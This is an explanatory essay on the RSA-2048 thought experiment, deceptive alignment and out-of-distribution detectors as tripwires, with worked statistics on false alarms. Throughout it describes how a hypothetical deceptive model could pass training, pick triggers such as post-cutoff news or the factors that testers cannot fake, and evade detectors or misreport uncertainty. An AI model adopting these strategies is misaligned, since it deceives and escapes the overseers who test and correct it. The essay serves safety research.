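# The RSA-2048 thought experiment and the false-alarm problem in out-of-distribution detection

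## Background: hidden triggers, changing data and detectors

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an input to a machine-learning model is unlike its training data. Engineers mostly use it for routine purposes, such as noticing when a vehicle-recognition system trained on clear daytime pictures is given pictures taken in heavy fog. Some AI safety researchers propose also using it to guard against a model that behaves well throughout training and testing but misbehaves later, on an input its developers never showed it. A thought experiment about the number RSA-2048 describes an extreme case, in which the developers could not have shown the model the input even if they had thought of it. Researchers disagree about whether a detector could catch such an input without also flagging a large share of ordinary inputs.

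### Training, deployment and the deceptive model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (the parameters) that together turn an input text into an output text. To train it, developers choose an objective that scores the outputs, and a learning algorithm gradually changes the parameters to raise the scores. Deployment begins when the developers release the finished model to users, and the model then receives inputs that nobody selected. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) stress that after training, the model's actions depend on whatever procedure its parameters now contain, and the objective matters only through its past influence on the parameters.

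Hubinger and colleagues give the toy example of an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. The developers reward it for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward, so the developers cannot tell from training scores which rule the agent has learned. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the two rules lead to different behavior. They call an agent that still finds the door robustly aligned. An agent that competently goes to the red objects is pseudo-aligned, because its goal agreed with the objective on past training data but does not agree with it everywhere.

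The maze agent does not conceal its goal. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the term *deceptive alignment* for a more extreme failure, in which a capable model with a different goal learns to act as if it shared the training objective so that it can pursue its own goal later. Showing that goal during training could lead the learning algorithm to change the parameters that encode it.

Such a model needs some way to tell that "later" has arrived. Its trigger is the input or evidence that makes it switch from good behaviour to bad, and making that switch is called defecting. A trigger could be as simple as a news story dated after training ended. Testers can only observe a model's behaviour on inputs they can give it, so if the trigger is not among those, a deceptive model and a well-behaved one produce the same test results. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that the machine-learning systems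 of the time did not produce dangerous models with their own goals, but they left open whether future systems would.

### RSA-2048

RSA is one of the most widely used encryption schemes. Its security depends on how hard it is to recover two large primes from their product, even though multiplying them is easy. Starting in 1991, RSA Laboratories issued a series of challenge numbers, each the product of two undisclosed primes, and invited anyone to find the primes. RSA-2048 is the largest of them, with 2,048 binary digits (bits), or 617 decimal digits. It carried a $200,000 prize until the contest closed in 2007, and it remains unfactored.

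Checking a proposed factor is much easier than finding one. When an engineer posted a 130-digit factor of a smaller challenge number, RSA-260, in September 2026, anyone could confirm it with a single division, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explained. A program, or a language model with access to one, could likewise recognise the right primes for RSA-2048 at once, even if it had no way to find them.

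The record for factoring RSA numbers rose quickly in 2026. The numbers' names make the record hard to follow because some give the length in decimal digits and others in bits (Cook, *New RSA number factored*). RSA-260 has 260 digits, or 862 bits, and the engineer Eric Lu announced its factors on 3 September. Sixteen days later, Ivezic (2026) reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that a researcher at the AI company Anthropic had factored an 896-bit number using its language model Claude and idle graphics processors (GPUs). On 1 December, the anonymous monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) still listed RSA-896 as the public record.

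To factor RSA-260, Lu used the general number field sieve, a long-established method, and moved its heaviest steps onto GPUs. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), the computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, at an equivalent cost of some $414,000. Cook estimates that a 2,048-bit number would take roughly 10 billion times as much work, which is more than a hundred billion years on one GPU. That factor is rough. *Is RSA broken?* puts RSA-2048 at about 35 billion times the difficulty of RSA-896. Since RSA-896 is harder than RSA-260, its ratio should be smaller than Cook's, so the two estimates cannot rest on the same model. By either estimate, ordinary computers could not feasibly factor RSA-2048.

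That conclusion applies to publicly known methods. In late November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI laboratory had broken 2,048-bit RSA. Many readers connected it with an Anthropic paper of 30 November, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) made clear that the paper did not concern RSA. 路老闆's *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎？* (2026) reviewed official statements up to 5 December and found no government, company or research team that claimed to have broken or weakened RSA-2048. It also recorded a 2 December notice from the US National Security Agency, which said that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect the security of some current encryption systems but did not name the systems.

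A large enough quantum computer would find the primes with Shor's algorithm, a 1994 factoring method that ordinary computers cannot run efficiently. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent estimate for a complete machine, which is 22,593 physical qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) and 3.14 days of running time. Most of the team work at Alice & Bob, a company that develops this type of qubit. The estimate rests on demanding assumptions, including that a bit flip, one of the two main kinds of error, occurs in each qubit only about once in a hundred years, far more rarely than anyone has yet measured. If bit flips occur about once an hour in each qubit, the machine would need some 45,000 qubits.

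Estimates of the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 have been falling fast. In *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, Sharma and Lau (2026) trace them from about 20 million in 2019 to under one million in 2025, and then to around 100,000 and around 10,000 in proposals for other hardware with different running times. They themselves reduce the number of logical operations, by 46 per cent in the best case. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he found the 100,000-qubit claim plausible but had not verified it. All of these are calculations about machines that do not exist, and Cook remarks that existing quantum computers cannot yet factor 21 "without cheating".

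### Drift, and the oddness of a single input

Deployment data never quite matches training data. Most of the mismatch is ordinary and harmless, and is called drift. For example, users soon ask a language model to summarise reports of an election held after its training cutoff, the date when its developers stopped collecting text. The reports are full of names and events that were not in the training data. Or a programmer pastes in code that relies on a library released last month, whose function names appear nowhere in the training text. In both cases the model is doing an old task with new input.

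Statisticians describe this pattern in terms of an input X and its right output Y. In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(X), differs between training and deployment, while P(Y | X), the relation between an input and its right output, stays the same. The new library fits this description well, since it doesn't change what counts as a bug. News can also change P(Y | X). The model has seen the question "Who is the prime minister?" many times, but the right answer may change after an election. A detector that examines only inputs can't detect this change, because the question looks familiar.

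A change in the whole population of inputs is also different from a single unusual input. *Distribution Shift*, the guide to DataEval, a software library for checking data sets, describes separate tools for the two. Drift detectors compare a whole batch of incoming data with the training data, while OOD detectors score one sample at a time. The guide's examples are images, but the distinction also applies to text. If programming questions make up twice the share of a model's inputs that they did in training, and all are of a familiar kind, the batch has shifted even though no single question is unusual. Conversely, one bizarre prompt among a million barely changes the batch's statistics, so a batch test would miss it.

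A trigger may arrive only once, in a single prompt, so proposals to catch one score each input individually. But drift also makes individual inputs look odd. The code with the unknown function names is unlike anything in the training data, and a detector may score it as anomalous.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

An OOD detector gives each input an *anomaly score*, a number that is higher when the input is less like the training data. The operator chooses a *threshold*, and the detector flags every input that scores at or above it. *Recall* is the share of dangerous inputs that the detector flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that it flags.

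The table shows an invented case of 1,000 inputs, 10 dangerous and 990 harmless, each scored from 1 (familiar) to 4 (very unusual). Each row gives the number of inputs with one score and the outcome if the operator sets the threshold at that score.

| Anomaly score | Harmless inputs | Dangerous inputs | Recall | False-positive rate | False alarms among all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 5 | 50% | 0.9% | 9 of 14 |
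| 3 | 90 | 4 | 90% | 10% | 99 of 108 |
| 2 | 198 | 1 | 100% | 30% | 297 of 307 |
| 1 | 693 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 990 of 1,000 |

With the threshold at 3, the detector flags nine of the ten dangerous inputs, those scoring 3 or 4, so recall is 90 per cent. It also flags 99 of the 990 harmless inputs, a false-positive rate of 10 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 2 catches the last dangerous input but triples the false alarms. Raising it to 4 removes most of the false alarms but misses half of the dangerous inputs.

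Researchers often compare detectors without choosing a threshold by using the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The table contains 10 × 990 = 9,900 pairs of one dangerous and one harmless input. The dangerous input scores higher in 9,162 pairs and ties in 603, so the AUROC is (9,162 + 301.5) / 9,900, or about 0.96.

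That looks like an excellent detector, and yet at the threshold of 3 it produces eleven false alarms for every true one. The AUROC sets one dangerous input against one harmless input, whereas the stream of 1,000 holds 99 harmless inputs for each dangerous one. The number of false alarms per true alarm is

(false-positive rate ÷ recall) × (harmless inputs ÷ dangerous inputs),

which here is (0.10 ÷ 0.90) × 99 = 11. Now let only one input in a million be dangerous and leave the detector exactly as it is. Its recall, its false-positive rate and its AUROC do not change, and the false alarms rise to about 111,000 for each true one. To get down to a single false alarm per true alarm at the same recall, the detector would need a false-positive rate of less than one in a million.

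Developers can also measure the false-positive rate more easily than recall. They have plenty of harmless data and can set the threshold at a chosen percentile of its scores, as one of DataEval's detectors does. The 95th percentile, for instance, gives a false-positive rate of about 5 per cent as long as deployment data resembles that reference data. To measure recall, developers need examples of the dangerous inputs, and they have none for a trigger that nobody can produce.

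## The thought experiment: a trigger that no tester can produce

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, published the RSA-2048 example in early 2019, when he revised a February 2018 essay on how developers might ensure that a system never fails catastrophically, even on a rare or unfamiliar input. The 2018 version did not mention RSA-2048, but it warned that testers would miss some failures however hard they looked, because the world is far more complex than any training procedure. In June 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues listed a factorization of RSA-2048 among the signs that a deceptive model could use to detect that training is over. Hubinger returned to the example later that year in a blog post, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, and credited Christiano with it.

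### How the example works

Christiano meant the example as a problem for adversarial training, in which an adversary, usually another model, searches for inputs on which the model being trained behaves unacceptably. Whenever the adversary finds one, the learning algorithm changes the model's parameters to make that behaviour less likely. In his post, Hubinger counts honest mistakes as acceptable, along with failing to do anything interesting, so the adversary only has to look for seriously bad behaviour. If it could find every input that leads to such behaviour, the trained model would behave acceptably on all inputs.

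Christiano then described a model for which this fails, calling it a "simple but silly example". A commenter quotes the passage under a later forum post, *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*. The model picks a cryptographic puzzle, such as factoring RSA-2048. It behaves badly when its input contains a solution and well otherwise.

Suppose the developers give the adversary a complete and correct description of this rule. The adversary can now describe exactly which inputs would expose the model, namely any text that contains the two primes, but it cannot produce one without first factoring RSA-2048. It searches, finds nothing, and gives the learning algorithm nothing to penalise. The developers release the model with the rule intact. Years later somebody factors RSA-2048 and publishes the primes, a user pastes them into a prompt, and the model defects.

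The last step assumes that somebody will eventually find the primes and that the primes will then reach the model. Hubinger thought it likely that someone would publish a factorization at some point. That would take either a large quantum computer or an unexpected mathematical advance. If neither ever comes, the model keeps behaving well.

The puzzle is hard even for someone who knows the rule. If the trigger were a secret password, an adversary that understood the model could read the password out of the rule and type it in. The RSA-2048 rule contains only the public number and a test for its factors, and the test doesn't help find them. Hubinger points out that the same holds for any condition that is easier to check than to produce. He adds a harder variety, in which nobody knows whether any input meets the condition. One commenter on the forum post suggests an input whose hash is all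 zeroes under SHA-512, a standard function that turns any text into 512 random-looking bits. Such an input almost certainly exists, but nobody has proved it. Mathematicians do know that RSA-2048 is not prime, so an adversary can prove that a bad input exists, even though it cannot produce one.

### Why more searching does not help

The odds of stumbling on the primes are easy to work out. Assume that RSA-2048 is the product of two primes of 1,024 bits each, the usual choice for a number of this size. There are about 9 × 10^307 whole numbers with exactly 1,024 bits. Near a large number x, roughly one number in ln x is prime, and the natural logarithm of 2^1024 is about 710. That leaves about 1.27 × 10^305 primes to choose from, two of which divide RSA-2048. One random guess therefore succeeds with probability

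2 ÷ (1.27 × 10^305) ≈ 1.6 × 10^−305.

If a billion computers each made a billion billion guesses a second for ten billion years, they would make about 3 × 10^44 guesses, and the chance that any guess was right would still be below 10^−260.

Adversaries usually do much better than blind guessing because they can learn from near misses. If one wording makes a chatbot slightly rude, the adversary tries similar wordings and works towards a very rude answer. Christiano's model gives the adversary no near misses to learn from. A prime that differs from a factor of RSA-2048 only in its last digit doesn't divide it, and the model behaves as well on that prime as on any other wrong guess. The adversary can exploit only the arithmetic of the number itself. Factoring algorithms do this and are vastly better than guessing, but they are still far from being able to factor RSA-2048.

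Developers might reply that a very long run of clean tests ought to count for something. It often does, and Hubinger's post works out how much in a simpler case, where the model misbehaves at random with the same unknown probability at every step. Suppose the developers begin by treating all values of that probability as equally likely, and then observe n acceptable steps in training. The chance of at least one unacceptable step during m steps of deployment is then

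m ÷ (n + m + 1).

After a million clean steps, the risk over the next ten thousand is about 1 per cent, and over the next million it is about 50 per cent. Even when the formula holds, then, the developers need far more testing than use to keep the risk low. The formula holds only if the training and deployment steps are independent draws from the same distribution. The factors of RSA-2048 have no realistic chance of appearing in training, so even a billion clean tests give the developers no information about what the model will do when they appear in its input.

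Hubinger also considers a deceptive model that can find no difference between training and deployment. Such a model could still defect at random and hope that its first defection comes after release. If it behaves well at each step with probability p, its chance of getting through n training steps and then defecting at least once in m deployment steps is p^n × (1 − p^m). This is largest when p^m = n ÷ (n + m). For a million training steps and ten thousand deployment steps, its chance of success is at most about 0.4 per cent. A model that waits for the factors passes every test and then succeeds whenever the factors reach it. Developers would remove this second strategy if they could make training and deployment indistinguishable, but Hubinger expects that to be difficult, especially against a model that is actively looking for differences.

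### Would training produce such a model?

Christiano's model is a counterexample to the general claim that a model has no bad inputs if a sufficiently capable adversary searches for concrete ones and finds none. One counterexample, even an artificial one, is enough to refute this claim, and a stronger adversary would not help unless it could factor RSA-2048. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) defends this way of arguing by saying that anyone who asks for a general guarantee is also asking about rare and difficult inputs. It accepts that methods which fail in the worst case may succeed in restricted settings. Developers who want fewer failures, and do not claim to have ruled them all out, can still use adversarial training for the failures it finds.

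None of this is evidence that any training process would produce a model with such a rule. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), a theoretical paper that Christiano co-wrote, compares a deceptive model to one with a *backdoor*, a trigger and response that an attacker has deliberately planted. Both behave like a cooperative model except on inputs that are rare in training. However, the paper's attacker must make the backdoor work for a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a deceptive model's trigger could be anything. But a deceptive model has no attacker, so its bad behaviour must somehow arise from its architecture and training data. The developers can inspect both, and the paper suggests that this may give them enough information to find the trigger.

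*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) summarises the sceptic's case as "SGD is not a cryptographer", where SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the usual learning algorithm. The paper calls this a reasonable objection to earlier proofs, which rely on an attacker who engineers the worst case. It responds with the hypothesis that ordinary safety training can play the attacker's role without anybody intending it. Even if that is right, it would explain only how training might hide bad behaviour, not how a test for prime factors would get into the model.

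I think the sceptic is right about a literal, built-in factoring test.

The primes never occur in the training data, so the learning algorithm never rewards a model for reacting to them. A model would more plausibly come to react to them through general reasoning. A capable model with a goal of its own might work out that it is in training and then accept only very strong evidence that training has ended, such as the factors of RSA-2048.

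Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the incentive with an agent on a small grid. The developers reward it for going to corner A, but its own goal is corner B. It runs five times, and only the first two runs are training. If it goes to B during training, the learning algorithm changes its goal to A, so it reaches B just once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its goal and reaches B in the remaining three. The agent therefore reaches B more often by going to A until training ends.

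They name three conditions for a real model to be in this position. Its goal must extend beyond the next change to its parameters, it must have some understanding that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and it must expect the threat of modification to go away at some point. They stress that these conditions can be possible without being likely.

The agent on the grid is told when training ends, but a real model would have to work it out. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training selects deceptive models for caution and discernment about when to defect, because those that defect too early get corrected. *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* makes a similar point about testing. Penalising the deception that testers discover may teach a model to behave well in general, or may only push its bad behaviour into situations the tests do not cover.

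How often training would produce a deceptive model is an open question. In *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, an early 2024 interview from The Inside View, Hubinger said he had spent a lot of time on the question and found the evidence "very weak". He thought the evidence suggested deception was reasonably likely, but he did not ask others to agree.

### The objection that the example is contrived

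The forum post calls the RSA-2048 example contrived but very useful for thinking, and Hubinger told The Inside View that it was a toy example that one probably would not find in practice. His interviewer objected that hardly any user will ever paste the factors of RSA-2048 into a chat, and asked why a deceptive model would base its plans on an event with perhaps a 0.01 per cent chance.

Hubinger agreed that it would not happen often, and answered that a deceptive model can be conservative. It needs some opportunities to defect in deployment and no mistakes in training. In effect, the model runs its own detector, for which a false positive is a test that it classifies as real use. If its cue gives a false positive once in 1,000 tests on average, its chance of getting through 10,000 independent tests without one is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Low recall is a much smaller problem for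 the model, since it only misses some chances to defect. The factors of RSA-2048 are an extreme choice of cue, with practically no false positives and very low recall.

Hubinger also expected models to get more opportunities to find the trigger. A model that can query the internet can search for whether anyone has found the factors, instead of waiting for a user to mention them. Many deployed assistants can now search the internet. Searching would make the model more likely to find its trigger, but it would also leave an odd query in the logs, where developers could notice it.

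The interviewer raised another objection, from the AI researcher Nora Belrose. She expects a dangerously deceptive model to need many triggers to recognise deployment in many contexts. Safety training might then remove most of them and make the deceptive strategy less likely to survive. Hubinger replied that his experiments did not rule this out, and that nobody could predict the result until someone had trained models with more complex triggers.

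### Cheaper cues, and which of them a tester can fake

Hubinger's 2019 post suggests that a model could use the date, rather than number theory, to guess that training is over. In training data taken from the web, the date would be closely tied to whether the model is still in training. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments of 2024, he and his colleagues planted a trigger of this kind, the year stated in the system prompt (the developers' standing instructions to a model). He admitted to The Inside View that testers could fake this trigger, since they only have to type a different year.

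Real events are harder to fake than a date. Price and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, studied whether news from after the training cutoff could serve as a trigger. They first found that a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, could distinguish events before the cutoff from events after it with 90 per cent accuracy. They then trained models to misbehave when a prompt contained headlines from after the cutoff, and to behave normally otherwise.

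Further training on helpful, honest and harmless answers worked well against this backdoor, although it had worked poorly against simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger model the researchers tested. They took the results as early evidence that standard safety measures are enough for models of this size. So a backdoor whose trigger is more natural than a fixed phrase is not necessarily harder to remove. But these models were small by today's standards, and the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves.

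A model could also look for signs that it is being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and had models judge which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.83, while people reached 0.92. Newer models may well do better. A score of 0.83 is far above guessing, but a deceptive model that relied on such a judgment would either misbehave during some tests or have to limit its misbehaviour to cases where it was very confident that it was not being tested. The experiment also measured only whether models could recognise a test when asked, not whether they would behave differently because of it.

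The table compares these cues by whether a tester can present them before release.

| Cue | Can a tester present it before release? |
|---|---|
| A later year in the system prompt | Yes, by typing it |
| News from between the training cutoff and release | Yes, with real reports |
| News from after release | Only as invented reports, which a capable model might see through |
| The absence of any sign of a test | Partly: testers can remove the signs they know about and replay real conversations |
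| A web page announcing that someone has factored RSA-2048 | Yes, with a fake page |
| The factors themselves | No |

The two rows about RSA-2048 differ because a model can check the factors but has to take an announcement on trust. A cautious deceptive model would therefore ignore the announcement and wait for the factors. News from after release is the more practical worry. Testers can invent a headline, but they cannot reproduce several years of events in full detail, and the forum post argues that the future will contain many things nobody can predict or simulate. It presents RSA-2048 as the worst case of this problem and argues that a solution for the worst case should also work for milder ones. This is less likely to hold for detectors than for testing, because news is also one of the most common forms of harmless drift.

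Testers lack the trigger only until the factors of RSA-2048 appear in the world. After that, as the forum post notes, developers can show the factors to the model and see what it does. This check catches a model that misbehaves as soon as it sees the factors, provided that the developers run it before the model encounters them in use. If the factors first arrive in an ordinary prompt, the model's operator receives them at the same time as the model and can still act on that prompt before the model answers.

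## The case for flagging unfamiliar inputs

Running a detector alongside the deployed model is easier than finding the trigger in testing, because the detector only has to flag a prompt when someone else puts the trigger in it. The alarm gives the operator a reason to hold that prompt back. Researchers call a detector a tripwire when its alarm stops the model or hands the case to a safer process.

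### Why the detector need not know the trigger

In practice, developers would not know which input triggers a change in a model's behavior, or even whether such a trigger exists. If they knew that the trigger was the factors of RSA-2048, they would not need a detector of unfamiliar inputs, because a few lines of code could check every long number in a prompt.

Training tends to correct a model that often meets its trigger and defects, so a deceptive model that survives training must have a trigger that was absent from the training data or very rare in it. When the trigger appears, the prompt differs from the training data in at least one respect. An OOD tripwire built from the training data might detect that difference without its builders having to guess whether the trigger will be a pair of primes, a hash or a news story.

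Plaut's research agenda from UC Berkeley, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, treats deception as part of a wider class of failures. If a system behaved well in training but does harm in deployment, it has probably encountered something that differs from training. Plaut allows for exceptions, such as a fault that also existed in training but was too rare for anyone to notice. For a deceptive model, the difference is that it is no longer supervised, and Plaut describes this change as itself a distribution shift. He also gives more ordinary examples, such as neural networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays and did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. A good detector would therefore be useful to operators even if no deceptive model ever appeared.

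The argument has two weak points. First, a model that defects at random has no trigger for a detector to flag. Second, a prompt can differ from the training data only in ways the detector doesn't measure. The trigger might be a new combination of familiar phrases, or the absence of a clue that was present in every test. RSA-2048 is an easier case because its factors, each about 309 digits long, appear in no training text.

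### An agenda borrowed from hazardous industries

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) expected that organisations like those that run nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control might one day operate powerful machine-learning systems, and would need anomaly detectors to warn them of hazards. Anomaly detection is the broader field that includes OOD detection. They wanted detectors with high recall and few false alarms, because operators who get too many false alarms stop responding to them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. They also wanted detectors to help with triage by separating harmless anomalies from dangerous ones.

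Their claim about deception was more tentative. They worried that training a model to win human approval might teach it to mislead people, and suggested that anomaly detectors could help spot this and decide when to stop the model. To show that evading a monitor can be advantageous, they cited digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" while an experimenter monitored them, and Volkswagen cars built to cheat emissions tests. These cases make covert behaviour plausible, but they are not evidence that an anomaly detector would catch it.

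Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, are equally cautious, and say only that anomaly detection might in future help to detect deception. They recommend it as one layer among several, so that one safeguard can stop what another misses. They also count reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

nines, so 99 per cent is two nines and 99.9 per cent is three. This way of counting shows why an imperfect tripwire could be worth having. Suppose a deployed model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe when it meets a trigger, and a tripwire with 90 per cent recall prevents the harm in every case it flags. The chance falls to 0.1 per cent, a gain of one nine. But the 90 per cent is an assumption, since developers cannot measure recall on a real deceptive model's triggers.

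Thomas Woodside and Hendrycks made the most ambitious case in a 2022 forum post. They listed deceptive systems among the hazards that anomaly detection could uncover, and described an "AI watchdog" that would identify rogue systems well before they could do damage. They also wanted tripwires for systems that developers did not yet consider safe. They gave the field their top rating for importance but a middling one for tractability. They wrote that even perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs would not come close to solving anomaly detection.

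The post also lists criticisms, which the two did not necessarily share. One is that an alarm about a rogue model is useless if nobody can stop the model by then. This applies less to a tripwire on inputs than to one that watches for bad behaviour, because the input arrives before the model acts on it. This advantage requires the tripwire to check everything the model reads, including web pages and files. Otherwise, a model that searches the internet for the factors would receive them unchecked. Another criticism is that a detector limits the damage from a deceptive model but does not make the model honest.

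Both the 2021 paper and the forum post pair anomaly detection with the search for backdoors, which they also call trojans. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that some researchers plant hidden functions and others try to find them. Detector builders could then at least measure recall on the planted triggers.

Woodside and Hendrycks thought such work was a way to start on the problem of deceptive models, but they gave reasons it might not carry over. Most trojans at the time only made a classifier give the wrong label, and a deceptive model might hide its behaviour very differently from a human attacker. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post about the theoretical paper Christiano co-wrote, likewise accepts that the strength of the analogy limits what the results imply for deception.

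### Three ways to score unfamiliarity

A detector has to score how much an input differs from the training data. Three common scores are based on a model's confidence, its internal activity and the predictability of the text.

**Maximum softmax probability.** A classifier computes a raw score z for each of its K possible answers, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) ÷ [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

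The anomaly score is 1 minus the largest of the class probabilities. Suppose a classifier labels vehicles as cars, buses or lorries. For a clear picture of a car, its raw scores might be 4, 1 and 0, so the probability of "car" is 0.94 and the anomaly score is 0.06. In fog, the raw scores might be 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, so the top probability is only 0.40 and the anomaly score is 0.60.

This score takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes the probabilities anyway. However, it measures uncertainty about the output rather than unfamiliarity with the input. A language model can assign low probability to every candidate for the next word in an ordinary sentence, because many words would fit. And a deceptive model that recognises its trigger may assign high probability to its response, which would give a low anomaly score to an input that should be flagged.

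**Mahalanobis distance.** Here the detector looks inside the network. As an input passes through a chosen layer, it produces a list of numbers, the activations, written h(x). The developers run many training inputs through the network and record the mean of these lists, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. The score of a new input x is

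D(x) = √[(h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)].

Dividing by the covariance makes the distance depend on what is normal for this network. Suppose two activations each have a standard deviation of 1 and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If an input puts both one standard deviation above their means, its distance is 1.03. If it puts one above and the other below, its distance is 4.47, although each value alone is just as common as before. The score can therefore detect an unusual combination of ordinary values, but only if the chosen layer represents what makes the input unusual. If the layer represents the factors of RSA-2048 only as "a long number", the score won't distinguish them from any other long number.

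**Perplexity.** A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability based on those before it. The perplexity of a text with n tokens is

exp(−[ln p_1 + … + ln p_n] ÷ n),

where p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came i-th. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Higher values mean less predictable text.

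Because perplexity is an average, a long prompt can hide a short trigger. If five tokens with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each are added to 1,000 tokens with a probability of 1 in 10 each, the perplexity rises only from 10 to about 10.35. A detector can avoid this by scoring short stretches of text separately, since a stretch containing only those five tokens has a perplexity of 10,000.

A factor of RSA-2048 would stand out on this measure. No known method predicts its digits much better than chance, so if each token holds three digits, the model would assign a probability of roughly 1 in 1,000 to each of about 103 consecutive tokens. Any other random number of that length would score about the same. The detector can therefore flag the factors without being given them in advance, but for the same reason it can't distinguish them from a harmless random number.

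### What an operator can do with an alarm

The simplest response is to refuse the prompt. In a chat, the user then loses one answer. Refusing can do more harm when an agent is in the middle of a task, since stopping halfway through moving a company's database might leave the data in two incomplete copies. This is why Woodside and Hendrycks speak of a conservative fallback policy, a set of cautious actions that might include finishing or reversing the current step.

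A second, simpler model can serve as the fallback. It would answer flagged prompts less well, but if it is weak enough, it is unlikely to have worked out that it was in training and planned around that fact. The drop in quality matters little when the flagged prompts are easy. It matters much more if users bring their most unusual problems to the strong model, because the detector tends to send those to the weak one.

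Hendrycks and colleagues recommend both a fail-safe and a human who examines the flagged case. A reviewer will not learn much from looking at a 309-digit number, but can run a copy of the model on the prompt in an isolated environment and watch what it does. When no tester could have produced the trigger, the chance to do this is the most valuable thing an alarm offers, because it gives developers the trigger before the deployed model receives it. A model whose behavior depends on seeing the factors also has less reason than usual to treat the run as a test, since the prompt contains the evidence it required.

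Once reviewers have judged a batch of flagged inputs harmless, they can add them to the detector's reference data. With a Mahalanobis detector, that means recomputing μ and Σ with the new inputs included. Code that uses last month's library then scores as more familiar, so it need not set off the same alarm every day. But each update also widens the range of inputs the detector lets through, and a later trigger may fall inside that range.

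Developers can instead train the model itself on the flagged inputs. If a trigger is among them and the model misbehaves on it, the learning algorithm can then penalise that behaviour.

### Agents that ask for help

In the responses described so far, a separate program decides that an input is unfamiliar. Plaut proposes that the agent recognise unfamiliar inputs itself and ask for help. He argues that training cannot cover every situation, and that even good training leaves some situations ambiguous. He imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on a clear worktop and now finds a vase in its way. Its training doesn't establish whether breaking the vase matters. Having a person watch every move becomes impractical with many robots, and people often react too slowly. If each robot asks only when it is unsure, and does nothing risky while it waits, one person could supervise many robots.

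Plaut and his collaborators tested the idea in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent jumps over walls, gaps and enemies to reach a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent eventually collected it about 95 per cent of the time. But the agent had learned to go right, so when the researchers put the coin elsewhere, it went past the coin and on to the right-hand wall, still jumping skilfully. The researchers then let the agent hand control to a mentor for the rest of the level, and compared rules for when to do so by how much reward each earned for a given number of requests for help.

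Under one of the two best rules, the agent asked for help when its maximum softmax probability, the probability of its most likely action, fell below a threshold. Under the other, it asked with a fixed probability q at every step, whatever the input. The probability that it has asked by step t is then 1 − (1 − q)^t. If q is 1 per cent, that is 39 per cent after 50 steps and 95 per cent after 300, so the agent usually keeps control unless it is still wandering about after many steps. Several more sophisticated OOD detectors did no better than asking at random at the start of a level.

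Plaut calls this moderate success at best. He suspects that a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than the ones OOD researchers usually study. He also notes that asking blindly works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wrong goal were destructive, the agent might do damage before it asked.

The experiment assumes that a mentor with the right goal is available and that the agent has no motive to avoid asking for help. A deceptive model has such a motive. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty. He wants to use his method during training, not to catch such an agent after release. The agent would be designed to be uncertain about its true objective, so that asking for help is in its own interest. His agenda includes theoretical guarantees for this kind of learning. If a deceptive model has already passed through training,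 operators need a tripwire that does not depend on its cooperation.

### Whether training can defeat the detector

Developers who have a detector will be tempted to train against it. Thomas Larsen and Joshua Clymer debated this danger in 2022 while discussing whether a trojan-detection competition would help build tools that find deceptive models. Their exchange was in the comments on a survey of alignment research by Larsen and Eli Lifland.

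Larsen was unsure of his objection, which he offered as his understanding of what the alignment researcher John Wentworth would argue. If developers restart training whenever a tool finds deception, or have the learning algorithm penalise whatever the tool finds, they select for models in which the tool finds no deception. They may then end up with a deceptive model that the tool misses. A capable deceptive model might also start trying to evade the tool. Larsen therefore wanted to understand what makes training produce deception, so that developers could prevent it.

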